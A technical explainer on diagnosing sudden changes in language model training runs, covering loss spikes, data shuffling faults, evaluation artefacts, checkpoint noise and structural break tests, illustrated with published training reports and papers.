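# Attributing sudden behaviour changes during model training to specific causes

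## What can change during a training run, and what it means to name a cause

Developers train a large language model over weeks or months, and for most of that time its errors and abilities change slowly. Occasionally one of these shifts within a small fraction of the run, and the developers have to work out why before they can decide whether to continue, go back to an earlier copy or start again. At the Chinese video company Bilibili, a model with 1.9 billion parameters scored around 26 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU for its first trillion tokens (word pieces) of text, then climbed to about 33 within the next 200 billion. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Index SLM Technical Report* that the data mix and learning rate had stayed the same, and that they could not explain the jump.

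### How a run works

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, that turns text into a probability for every token that might come next. A training step adjusts those numbers once. The software draws a batch of text and computes the loss for each token in it, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. *How a model got its weights*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model puts a high probability on "sugar". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Each point on a loss curve is an average of these losses over many tokens. In a 32-billion-parameter run by Marin, an open project that publishes its training records, most steps used about 34 million tokens.

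Next the software works out the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how the loss would respond to a small nudge. An optimizer turns the gradient into a movement. Most teams use one called AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. Leaving aside a start-up correction and a term that shrinks the parameters slightly, it moves each parameter θ like this:

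θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far a step moves the model, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The running averages m and v are the optimizer state. The Bilibili team kept 90% of the old m and 95% of the old v at every step, so an unusual batch went on influencing the updates for another ten or twenty steps. The batch on which the loss rose may therefore not be the one that caused the rise.

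The team periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and usually of its optimizer state, which it can test or train further. In its 8-billion-parameter run, Marin kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps, or about 84 billion tokens at the initial batch size. The loss is recorded at every step, but exam scores exist only for the checkpoints someone tested, so a jump in an exam score is usually much harder to date. A run's seed fixes its random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. Its data mixture sets the proportion of data from each source. For the first 8 trillion tokens of its SmolLM3 model, the AI company Hugging Face used roughly 75% English web text, 12% web text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics, according to the company's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025).

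In many runs now, the learning rate rises during a short warm-up (100 steps at Bilibili, a couple of thousand at many other places), stays constant for most of the run, and then falls towards zero in a decay phase, which some teams call cooldown or annealing. Entering the decay phase produces a sudden change by itself. When Li and colleagues compared schedules on a small model, the loss stayed high through the constant phase and dropped quickly once the decay began. But teams seldom lower the learning rate without changing something else. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes cooldown as lowering the learning rate and switching to higher-quality data at the same time.

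Learning-rate schedules vary. For five of the six models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers held the learning rate constant to the end of pre-training and averaged the last checkpoints instead of decaying the rate, then lowered it during a further stage on more carefully chosen text. Next comes post-training, which no longer aims only to predict text. In its reinforcement-learning part, the model interacts with a search engine, a simulated user or another environment, a verifier scores the outcome, and the updates make successful behaviour more likely. A sudden change at this stage could therefore come from the rewards as well as the data.

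### Four shapes of sudden change

The most familiar sudden change is the loss spike, a sharp rise in training loss that may or may not reverse by itself. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had many. Some outsiders told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the loss curve looked acceptable, and the loss did come back down quickly. The working rule was that a spike is harmless if the model recovers fast and continues on its old path. That rule held for about 70,000 steps. By step 80,000 the run was spiking despite every limit the team had put on the size of its updates, which suggests that recovery from a spike is fairly weak evidence that a run is healthy.

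A lasting level shift starts like a spike, but the loss stays at its new level. This happened to Marin's training loss near step 190,000, during the first attempt at a decay phase. Validation loss, which is measured on text set aside for testing, did not change. A damaged model would normally do worse on both, so the pattern suggested a change in the training text. The engineers had seen the same pattern when they changed the data mixture, but this time they had not changed it.

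A change of slope is easier to miss, since nothing jumps. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that the loss of language models slows down abruptly early in training. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, the curve is close to two straight lines joined at a corner. After the corner, the loss at step T is approximately

L(T) = L_d · (t_d / T)^r

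where t_d is the step at the corner, L_d the loss there, and r the new, shallower slope. For OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the corner came at step 3,700 and r was 0.034, so doubling the length of training from then on cut the loss by only about 2.3%. Across eight models the corner fell between steps 3,700 and 6,000.

In the fourth shape, the model suddenly gets much better at one skill while the average loss curve stays smooth. If one token in a thousand depends on a skill and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 3 to 1, the average falls by 0.002, too little to notice on a noisy curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and looked for the moment it learned to carry. Grouping tokens by their loss curves did not reveal it, since only 51% of the tokens in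 even the best group involved a carry. When they split each token's loss according to the direction in which the parameters had moved, 97% of the tokens in one group involved a carry. More than a third of these groups showed a sudden improvement after the overall loss had flattened out.

That network had 9 million parameters, and a second one, for English text, had 40 million, so the method is untested at the size of commercial models. But the pattern seems to be general. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) analysed a released set of a million token-level loss curves from ordinary text and also found that losses fell in short steps at widely different times, though their average was smooth.

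### Where suspicion falls

Planned changes are the natural place to start looking for a cause, because the team knows when they happened. Some are set before the run begins, and others are made in response to problems. When SmolLM2, the predecessor of SmolLM3, lagged in mathematics and code, Hugging Face built new datasets and added them mid-run. Teams often change several things at once. At around 2.7 trillion tokens, Marin moved its 8-billion-parameter run to new hardware and, close to that date, tripled the batch size, raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0017, replaced the schedule and corrected the settings the model uses to track word positions. A brief spike followed, which the team attributed to the position settings, though it said it had not investigated. Economists would call these bundled events, meaning changes made too close together to separate their effects by date. The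 team's attribution may well be right, but the timing doesn't support it any more than it supports the other possible causes.

Accidental faults do not appear in the training plan. At about a trillion tokens, Hugging Face noticed that SmolLM3 was scoring below its smaller predecessor at the same point in training, although the loss curve looked fine. The team had split the model across pairs of processors and given both halves the same seed, so their initial parameters were correlated. The fault had been there from the first step and only its discovery was sudden, so searching the logs around the trillionth token would not have revealed it.

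The particular data drawn can change separately from the mixture, which fixes the proportions but not which documents arrive together. Marin's level shift seems to have come from how documents were grouped. To shuffle N blocks of data with little computation, the software sent block x to position (a·x + b) mod N. This visits every block exactly once, but if a is very small or very large, and the data is not already in random order, related documents come out in long runs. When the team reran training from step 160,000 with a better shuffle, the shift did not return. The team had also replaced some of the mathematics data, so the rerun does not strictly isolate the shuffle, but the steady validation loss makes the shuffle a much more likely cause.

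The last possible cause is the internal development of the network. The usual example is the induction head, a component that looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how models develop, describes how these heads form abruptly early in training. A mechanism can also grow gradually and the skill still appear all at once, when the general solution outweighs the memorised answers competing with it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models. In that case, an investigator may find nothing at the point in training where the skill appeared.

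Timing alone does not show that a component caused a change in behaviour either. Trott and a colleague tracked small models as they learned to distinguish the "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from the one in "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, parts of the network began attending to the adjective just as the skill appeared. Trott did not take this as proof that those parts produced the skill, and the two researchers went on to disable them at each checkpoint, which reduced performance but did not eliminate it.

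These possible causes are not always mutually exclusive. In Marin's case, a weak shuffling rule produced sequences of related documents, and those documents changed the loss. The software fault and the data were therefore both causes, at different points in the same causal chain.

### What counts as a cause

An event caused a change if, without the event and with everything else the same, the change would not have happened, or would not have happened when it did. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973 that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it". This is the guiding idea of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

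To keep "everything else the same", Lewis held the past fixed up to just before the event, and training runs show why. Marin tightened its limit on large gradients at about step 56,400 because the loss was spiking. The right comparison is the same spiky run, continued from the same step with the old limit. A team with a calm run would have left the limit alone, but it doesn't follow that keeping the old limit would have prevented the spikes, which began before the change.

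A question about cause can concern one particular run, with the seed and data order held fixed, or similar runs in which these random choices vary. Biderman and colleagues draw this distinction for tracing behaviour to training examples. Retraining on reshuffled data doesn't measure how much each example contributed to a particular finished model, and they note that researchers often confuse the two questions. Where chance plays a large part, Lewis's later definition is more useful. It counts an event as a cause if the change would have been much less likely without it. A single rerun with a new seed gives little evidence about that difference in likelihood.

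A cause must also be distinct from its effect. Saying that scores jumped "because the model went through a phase transition" only renames the jump, unless the speaker can identify a separate change inside the network.

People use the word "caused" for at least three different claims about a run, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The strongest claim is that the event caused the change, meaning that the change would never have happened without it. The Marin team believes this about its shuffle.

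A weaker claim is that the event only made the change come earlier or later, and that it would have happened anyway. Mircea and colleagues found that the fall in loss slowed in every model they looked at, but in OLMo-7B it slowed later than the trend across model sizes would suggest. They suspect this was because its warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. Sometimes one factor determines both what changes and when. In the controlled experiments of *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), the composition of the data determined which phases of learning a model went through and when.

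The third claim is that the event was needed but not enough. Hugging Face found that one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch and make the loss spike, but only because a new data loader was reading each document straight through. With the sequences properly shuffled, the same file would not cause a spike. Lewis's account requires only that a cause be necessary in the circumstances. So if someone repeats the event in another run and sees no change, they have not refuted the claim, because the other condition may be missing.

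Causes are harder to identify when a team reacts to its own measurements. Suppose a team adds mathematics data at step 100,000, but would otherwise have added it at step 110,000 after seeing the scores lag. Without the first addition, the improvement would still have come a little later, so by the plain comparison the data affected only when it came. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and their standard example is an assassin who holds fire because a partner has already shot. For a training run, one practical solution is to hold the team's later decisions fixed too, so that the comparison run doesn't get the data at step 110,000.

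Two tools from econometrics, the statistical side of economics, are useful here. A structural break test checks whether the process behind a series of measurements changed, for example in level or slope, and at what step, without needing a suspected cause. An event study starts from a suspected cause with a known date and compares what followed, period by period, with an estimate of what would have followed without it. That estimate usually comes from earlier values in the series or from other measurements that the event should not have affected, and the study's result can be no more reliable than the estimate.

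## Checking that the model changed and not the measurement

Structural break tests and event studies work on a series of measurements, and a jump in the series may not come from the model. To get an exam score, the team picks a checkpoint, puts each question into a prompt, turns the model's output into a mark and averages the marks. A change at any of these steps can make the score jump. Most checks for such changes can be run on saved checkpoints without new training, so it makes sense to run them before looking for a cause.

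Sometimes the team has changed what it evaluates. About 2.7 trillion tokens into its 8-billion-parameter run, Marin began evaluating a running average of the model's recent parameters instead of the latest ones. The averaged model's loss on web text was consistently 0.015 bits per byte lower (loss in base-2 logarithms, per byte of text). At first the team had the averaging backwards, so its early evaluations barely differed from those of the raw model. Correcting a mistake like that suddenly lowers the evaluation curve, even though training hasn't changed. The evaluation code therefore needs a dated log of changes, just as the run does.

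### Neighbouring checkpoints

The easiest check is to evaluate the checkpoints on either side of the jump. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model learns language better after a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences. They trained models with and without the warm-up and compared them on BLiMP, a grammar test made of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. At step 10,000, the end of training, one 500-million-parameter model scored 2.93 points higher with the warm-up than without it. But averaged over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, the model scored 0.28 points lower with the warm-up, and the warm-up version was ahead at only two of the six.

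The gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 2.02 points across those checkpoints, so a gap of 2.93 was not unusual. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models across twelve combinations of model size and training data. In six of them, the last checkpoint and the six-checkpoint average gave different rankings of the two models on grammar. On an average of ten other benchmarks, the two methods always gave the same ranking.

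These are comparisons between two runs, but a jump within one run is also a difference between two noisy scores. A sensible check compares several checkpoints from before the jump with several from after it. If the model changed permanently, the later scores should be similar. A single average taken across the jump would blur it. In a longer experiment with 3-billion-parameter models, the BLiMP gap was +3.1 points at 42 billion tokens, −0.7 at 84 billion and −15.5 at 100 billion. Those figures alone can't show whether the warmed-up model got much worse at grammar or the final checkpoint was an outlier.

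Neighbouring checkpoints may have been deleted by the time a team needs them. Marin saved temporary checkpoints far more often than permanent ones, but deleted the temporary ones as new ones came in. A team that notices a jump should stop the deletion before investigating.

### From pass/fail scores to probabilities

A jump that persists at neighbouring checkpoints can still come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and is scored as correct only if the model gets every one right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

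| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The accuracy per step rises evenly and the loss per step falls almost evenly, but the success rate rises by 9 points between the first two rows and by 25 between the last two. If the team tests only a few checkpoints, it will see the model mostly fail the task and then mostly pass it.

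*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, made this argument well known. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lacked and large ones suddenly had. For example, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models at adding four-digit numbers appeared to rise sharply with size. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that the small models had been scoring above chance. If a model's true success rate is one in a thousand, a test of 200 questions will give a score of zero about four times in five. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two pass/fail scoring rules. One required an exact match with the target text, and the other gave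 a mark only when the right option had the highest probability.

The second rule can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, writes the reported ability as the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ. If many questions sit just below the threshold, a small improvement in Z moves many of them above it at once.

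Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model. An investigator should therefore plot the probability of the right answer alongside the pass rate. If the probability rises smoothly, the jump only marks when a gradual improvement became large enough to show in the pass rate. There is then little point in searching the logs around that date, because the cause is whatever was improving the model over the whole period. The jump still matters to anyone who needs all ten steps right.

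Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an artefact, and later work found changes that still appear with a continuous score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, the models did no better than guessing until their training loss had fallen to about 2.2, after which their scores rose. Du and colleagues found the same turn when they measured the probability of the right answer or the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. But the improvement after the turn was gradual, which weakens the evidence for a sudden change. The Brier score had also started to improve earlier, although Du and colleagues note that a better Brier score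 doesn't always mean better answers.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give stronger evidence that a model can have a skill or lack it, with little in between. They made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to different random values, and retrained them on news text with 10% MMLU training questions mixed in. The copies fell into two groups. One scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The loss on the answers also split into two groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

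They found the same split in small models trained to add long numbers. They scored each sum by its highest-loss token, which is a continuous counterpart to requiring every digit to be right. Both experiments make a real jump within one run quite plausible, but they compare finished runs, so they don't show a single model crossing from one group to the other.

It is less clear how common such jumps are. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The survey also notes that continuous scores sometimes show groups of weak performers that pass/fail accuracy hides, so changing the scoring method can reveal a break as well as remove one.

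The unexplained rise at Bilibili, from about 26 to 33 on MMLU, started close to the 25 expected from guessing. The model may have already learned some of the material and only then learned to answer with a letter. Measuring the probability of the right answer at each checkpoint, both for the letter and for the full wording, would largely settle this.

### Prompt format

A model can do a task under one prompt and fail it under another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends varying the prompts and removing worked examples before claiming that an ability has emerged. The same checks apply when an ability seems to have vanished.

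After the first attempt at a decay phase, Marin's 32-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. This was nearly 22 points below the weakest model the team compared it with, though the run was strong on most other tests. The team had used the default prompt of a popular evaluation program. The score looked much more reasonable with prompts in another common format, OLMES. If the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic, it should have scored badly with both formats.

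The cause was a leak of the test questions into the training data. The team had changed its preprocessing to drop the file that contained them, but the cluster was still using a cached copy from before the change. Leaks normally raise a score, but this one lowered it because the leaked copies were in the OLMES format. The default prompt includes worked solutions with calculator notes in double angle brackets, which the leaked solutions lacked. The model had learned the solutions without the notes, so it assigned the notes very low probability and did much worse on those questions than on the same ones with the notes removed.

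So the model had changed, since it had been training on test answers, but not in the way the score suggested. Anyone who read the 54.7% as a measure of the model's arithmetic would have looked for whatever had damaged it. The leak may not fully explain the low score, though. The model also did poorly on MATH, a harder test that the team had no reason to think had leaked, and the team accepts that the model's weakness in mathematics may have other causes. After the second attempt at the decay phase, which used new mathematics data, the GSM8K score rose to 69.1%, still 7 points below OLMo 2 32B, the weakest of the comparison models.

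### Training loss against held-out loss

During the same decay phase, only the training loss shifted to a new level, near step 190,000. The held-out text is the same at every checkpoint, so the likely cause was a change in the training batches. Marin's software drew from each source separately in fixed proportions, which made an accidental change of mixture unlikely. The remaining explanation was the order of documents within each source. The team had already begun to question its shuffle, and the shift strengthened those doubts.

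A more direct test uses one checkpoint from before the shift to compute the loss on batches from after it. If that loss is also unusual, the difference is in the text.

Marin instead reran the decay phase with a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary digits of each block's position into two halves and mixes them over several rounds, scattering neighbouring blocks much more thoroughly than the old formula did. The level shift disappeared and all held-out losses improved, but the rerun also included the new mathematics data and, from around step 174,000, a set of educational Python code. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.3% to 42.7%, but that gain can't be divided between the shuffle and the data. It is also slightly uncertain whether the shuffle removed the level shift, because if the old mathematics files were the ones arriving in long runs, replacing them could have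 removed the shift under the old shuffle too.

Held-out loss can also mislead. During Marin's 8-billion-parameter run, the team had been lowering the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000. At step 200,000 it switched to 2,000 steps in every 20,000, hoping that a longer decay would show more progress. The loss fell on most of the held-out text that resembled the training data, such as web pages and Wikipedia, but rose markedly on tweets, Reddit posts and 4chan threads. This made it look as if the model had become worse at informal English.

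In fact the texts in some of those collections always ended with a space, while texts in the training data did not. The longer decay had sharpened the model's predictions, including its well-founded prediction that a text does not end with a space. In a tweet of 20 tokens, cutting the probability of the final space from 10% to 0.2% raises the average loss by about 0.2, which can easily outweigh a small improvement on the other 19 tokens. In an article of 2,000 tokens, the effect would be too small to notice. Most of the affected losses began to fall again after the initial rise.

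An investigator can catch this kind of thing by plotting loss against position in the text, or by looking at the tokens whose loss rose most. Later in the same run, Marin switched to a different selection of web text for its first long decay phase. The loss on C4, a standard web collection, went up a lot, although the resulting model did well on MMLU. The team again suspected a difference in formatting but did not investigate, so that explanation is only a guess.

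### How much noise to expect

Whether a jump in a score needs explaining depends on how much the score normally varies between checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, varied over a range of 1.7 points within its last 30 checkpoints. They propose measuring a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the last several checkpoints' scores divided by their mean, which requires no extra training.

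To see whether this measure reflects other kinds of randomness, they trained 20 more models of that size, ten differing only in their initial parameters and ten only in the order of their data. Benchmarks that were noisy from one checkpoint to the next also tended to be noisy across initial parameters (R² of 0.82) and across data orders (0.86). These correlations help identify noisy benchmarks, but the different kinds of noise could still differ in size. The last checkpoints of a run may also understate the noise in the middle, where many unexplained jumps occur, because they often fall in the decay phase, when the model changes less.

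With an estimate of the noise, the earlier comparison of checkpoints becomes a calculation. If a score has standard deviation s from one checkpoint to the next, the difference between the average of k checkpoints before a jump and k after it has standard deviation

s · √(2/k)

provided the checkpoints vary independently. For s = 1 point, that is 1.4 points with one checkpoint on each side and 0.6 with five. Checkpoints close together usually resemble one another, so the true figure is somewhat larger. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints made comparisons between models more reliable, and so did replacing accuracy with a measure based on loss.

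Some benchmarks are too noisy to fix. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, applied the method to the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model. The report dropped BoolQ, a yes/no test, because models kept switching between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

Averaging a run's checkpoints doesn't remove the effect of the seed, because they all share it. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one comparison with three seeds. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a text, the warm-up added 3.6, 3.4 and 2.7 points, which is convincing. On the science test OpenBookQA, it added 1.9 points with the first seed, more than the standard deviation across that run's checkpoints, but only 0.2 and 0 points with the other two.

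The variation between a model's own checkpoints is enough to establish whether that model changed, but claiming that the change would happen again in a similar run requires training with other seeds. A mean and standard deviation can summarize those runs poorly, as with the 80 models that Zhao and colleagues retrained. If half the runs score near 0% and half near 27%, the mean is not close to any run's score.

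### Splitting the average

A benchmark average can jump because of a few kinds of question, and it can stay level while several kinds change. The grammar test, BLiMP, is an example of the first problem. It has twelve groups of sentence pairs, and two of them were extremely unstable for the model with the misleading gain of 2.93 points. The effect of the warm-up had a standard deviation across checkpoints of 8.0 points on quantifiers (words such as "every" and "most") and 10.6 on words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar context. It was at most 3.9 in each of the other ten groups. Splitting the score by group would have shown where most of the noise was.

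This requires the investigator to know the right categories in advance, and sometimes even those are not enough. In the addition network of Kangaslahti and colleagues, the loss curves for different digit positions were clearly distinct, but those for sums with and without a carry were not. Predicting a token may depend on several skills that the network learns at different times, and the token's loss is the sum of their effects. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to separate these effects.

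It starts from the fact that a training step moves the model in a space with one dimension per parameter, and that any such movement can be written as a sum of movements along chosen directions. For a direction b and a token x, the change in loss between two checkpoints t and t+1 that comes from movement along b is approximately

(b · ∇L(x, θₜ)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ))

The first factor is the slope of that token's loss along b, and the second is how far the model moved along b. Suppose movement along one direction cut a token's loss by 0.5 while movement along another raised it by 0.4. The ordinary loss curve would show only the net fall of 0.1, while POLCA would show both changes. The full method also corrects for curvature, which makes little difference in practice.

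Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, which they expected to match real distinctions the network is learning. In the addition experiment they added one direction every 200 steps, 50 in all, each at right angles to the earlier ones. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over training, since those probably reflected the network swinging back and forth. For each remaining direction, they dropped the tokens whose loss had risen along it, nearly half of them on average. Then they added up each remaining token's changes in loss over time and grouped tokens with similarly shaped curves. They counted a group as a hidden breakthrough if its improvement sped up most sharply after step 1,000, when the overall loss was already flat.

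In the best group for carrying, 97% of the tokens were carry tokens, and the group contained about 74% of all carry tokens not set aside as outliers. More than a third of the POLCA groups had a late breakthrough, while none of the groups made from ordinary loss curves did. This second result depends heavily on the choice of directions. With random directions, the best carry group was still 90% carry tokens, but only 3% of groups had a late breakthrough. The recovery of carrying is therefore solid, since anyone can check which sums need a carry, but the number of hidden breakthroughs is much less certain.

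The test on English text has no such answer key. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers refined these descriptions by hand after looking at typical examples, so they could have seen patterns that aren't there. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, a difference that an average would conceal.

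A breakthrough along one direction may not change the model's behaviour, because movement along other directions may cancel it. In the English examples, the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. POLCA is therefore best used to find candidate changes, which a team would then have to confirm by testing the skill itself. It also needs far more checkpoints than a large run normally keeps. The addition experiment took measurements every 20 steps and the English one every 200, while Marin kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the main obstacles to using the method on larger models are the number of checkpoints and the compute needed to calculate the directions.

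## Dating a change with structural break tests

If a jump survives these checks, the next step is to find when the model changed, which narrows down the entries to examine in the run's log. Structural break tests do this by comparing how well a statistical model fits the series with and without a break. Economists developed these tests for series such as national output, and training curves violate several of their assumptions.

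This section uses one invented example throughout. A team tests 40 evenly spaced checkpoints. The last 20 scores average 1.5 points higher than the first 20, and the standard deviation within each half is 2 points.

### A date named in advance

Suppose the team planned to switch to a new data mixture just after checkpoint 20, and decided before the run to compare the scores before and after the switch. Chow's *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960) sets out the standard test for this situation.

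First the team fits one regression to the whole series. In the simplest case the regression is just an average, so the team subtracts the overall average from each score, squares the differences and adds them up. Here the sum is 174.5. Then it fits a separate average to each half and adds up the squared errors again, which gives 152. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether the improvement is more than noise would produce. The test statistic is

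F = [(S_whole − S_split) / k] / [S_split / (n − 2k)]

where S_whole and S_split are the two sums, n is the number of checkpoints and k the number of coefficients that may change (one, for an average). The top is 174.5 − 152 = 22.5 and the bottom is 152/38 = 4, so F is about 5.6.

For an average, the top of the F ratio can be written as (n₁n₂/n)·d², where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of checkpoints on each side, n is their total, and d is the difference between the two averages. That gives (20 × 20/40) × 1.5², which is again 22.5. If nothing changed, the top and bottom both estimate the variance of the noise, so F should be around 1. With these sample sizes, it would then exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time. The team's F is above 4.1, so they can reject "no change" at the usual 5% level.

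Testing for a break at the wrong date weakens the test. If the team had expected the change after checkpoint 10, the later group would have mixed ten scores from before the change with twenty from after it, and F would have been only 1.7. A team can choose the wrong date when an alteration takes a while to affect the score.

Most investigators choose which step to test after noticing a jump. They might look in the log, for example, and find that the learning rate changed at about that point. Although the date comes from the log, they picked that entry because of the jump, so the ordinary significance threshold no longer applies. Hansen (1992) made the same objection to testing whether the 1974 oil shock had affected national output, since economists had singled out 1974 because output slowed afterwards.

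### A date found by searching

The economist Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to compute the F statistic at every possible date and take the maximum. Few people used this at first, because nobody knew how large that maximum would be in a series with no break. Donald Andrews worked out the general theory in 1993.

The search usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the series, where a break would leave too few points on one side. With 40 checkpoints, that leaves 29 possible dates. Testing more dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a break, though the tests are far from independent because neighbouring dates share most of their data. By a rough calculation, a team that searched all 29 dates and kept the threshold of 4.1 would find a break in an unchanging series about three times in ten.

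Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, published a corrected table of thresholds, using 100,000 simulations instead of the original 10,000. For one coefficient and the usual 15% rule, the 5% threshold is 8.68. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the older value of 8.85, which is still in circulation. If the largest F in the example is the 5.6 at checkpoint 20, it is below both values and below the 10% threshold of 7.12.

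The threshold depends on how widely the team searched:

| Part of the run searched | Possible dates among 40 checkpoints | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One date, named in advance | 1 | 4.1 |
| 47% to 53% | 3 | 5.24 |
| 45% to 55% | 5 | 5.65 |
| 40% to 60% | 9 | 6.40 |
| 15% to 85% | 29 | 8.68 |
| 5% to 95% | 37 | 9.71 |

An F of 5.6 is significant when the team searches three dates but just misses significance when it searches five, so it is worth writing down the expected period before looking at the curve. Narrowing the range of dates to fit a jump that someone has already seen has the same fault as the oil-shock test.

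These thresholds come from theory for long series and can be too lenient for short ones. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a model of US economic growth with seven coefficients on about 50 years of quarterly data, a much longer series than 40 checkpoints. The largest statistic was 27, which gave a p-value of 0.008 under the standard theory. Hansen then simulated many series without a break, using the real model's explanatory variables and noise of the observed size. The p-value based on these simulations was 0.106.

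### Correlated checkpoints

The calculation so far treats the noise at each checkpoint as independent. But neighbouring checkpoints usually resemble each other, especially if the team evaluates a running average of the parameters. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 between checkpoints two apart, and so on. The variance of a long average is then larger by a factor of

(1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 3

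For estimating an average, the 40 checkpoints carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adjusting for this lowers F from 5.6 to about 1.9, which is not statistically significant even if the team chose the break date in advance.

Software can estimate this correlation and correct for it, but the correction is unreliable in short series. Casini and Perron (2018) write in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that the corrected tests can still give too many false alarms when the correlation is strong. Some tests can also miss a real jump, because they estimate the noise from a fit with no break and the jump inflates that estimate. In simulations that Casini and Perron describe, one such test became less likely to detect a jump as the jump grew, and its chance of detection fell as low as zero. They recommend tests that estimate the noise after allowing for the break, as the F in the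 example does.

### Several breaks

A run may change more than once, and a test that searches for a single break can miss every change. Suppose a score drops for the middle 20 of the 40 checkpoints and then recovers completely. The best single break explains only a third of the variation caused by the dip, and the test counts the rest as noise.

Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, describe a method that gives exactly the same answer as trying every combination of break dates, but much faster. There are 9,139 ways to place three breaks among 40 checkpoints and 575,757 ways to place five. Any arrangement divides the series into unbroken stretches, though, and only 820 stretches are possible. The method computes the squared error of each stretch once. It then finds the best way to divide the first ten checkpoints, the first eleven, and so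 on, each time adding one final stretch to the best division of the checkpoints before it.

Adding breaks always reduces the squared error, so the team also needs a rule for when to stop. One approach tests for a single break, then for a second given the first, and so on until a test finds no further break. If the metric dips and then fully recovers, this approach can stop at the first test and miss both breaks. Casini and Perron recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against any number up to about five, and adding breaks one at a time only if that test rejects the hypothesis.

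### Watching a run in progress

A team watching a live run can use CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), the classic method for noticing a change soon after it happens. At each checkpoint, the team predicts the score from earlier scores, divides the prediction error by its expected size and adds the result to a running total. The total fluctuates around zero if nothing changes and drifts upwards after a lasting rise in the score.

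In the example, the first error after the rise averages 0.75 units of noise. Later errors shrink as the new scores raise the running average, reaching about 0.38 by the last checkpoint. By then the sum of the errors has drifted by about 10, but noise alone would give it a standard deviation of about 6, so a change of this size would be easy to miss. Zivot notes that CUSUM mainly detects shifts in the overall level, and that summing the squared errors instead can reveal a change in the noise.

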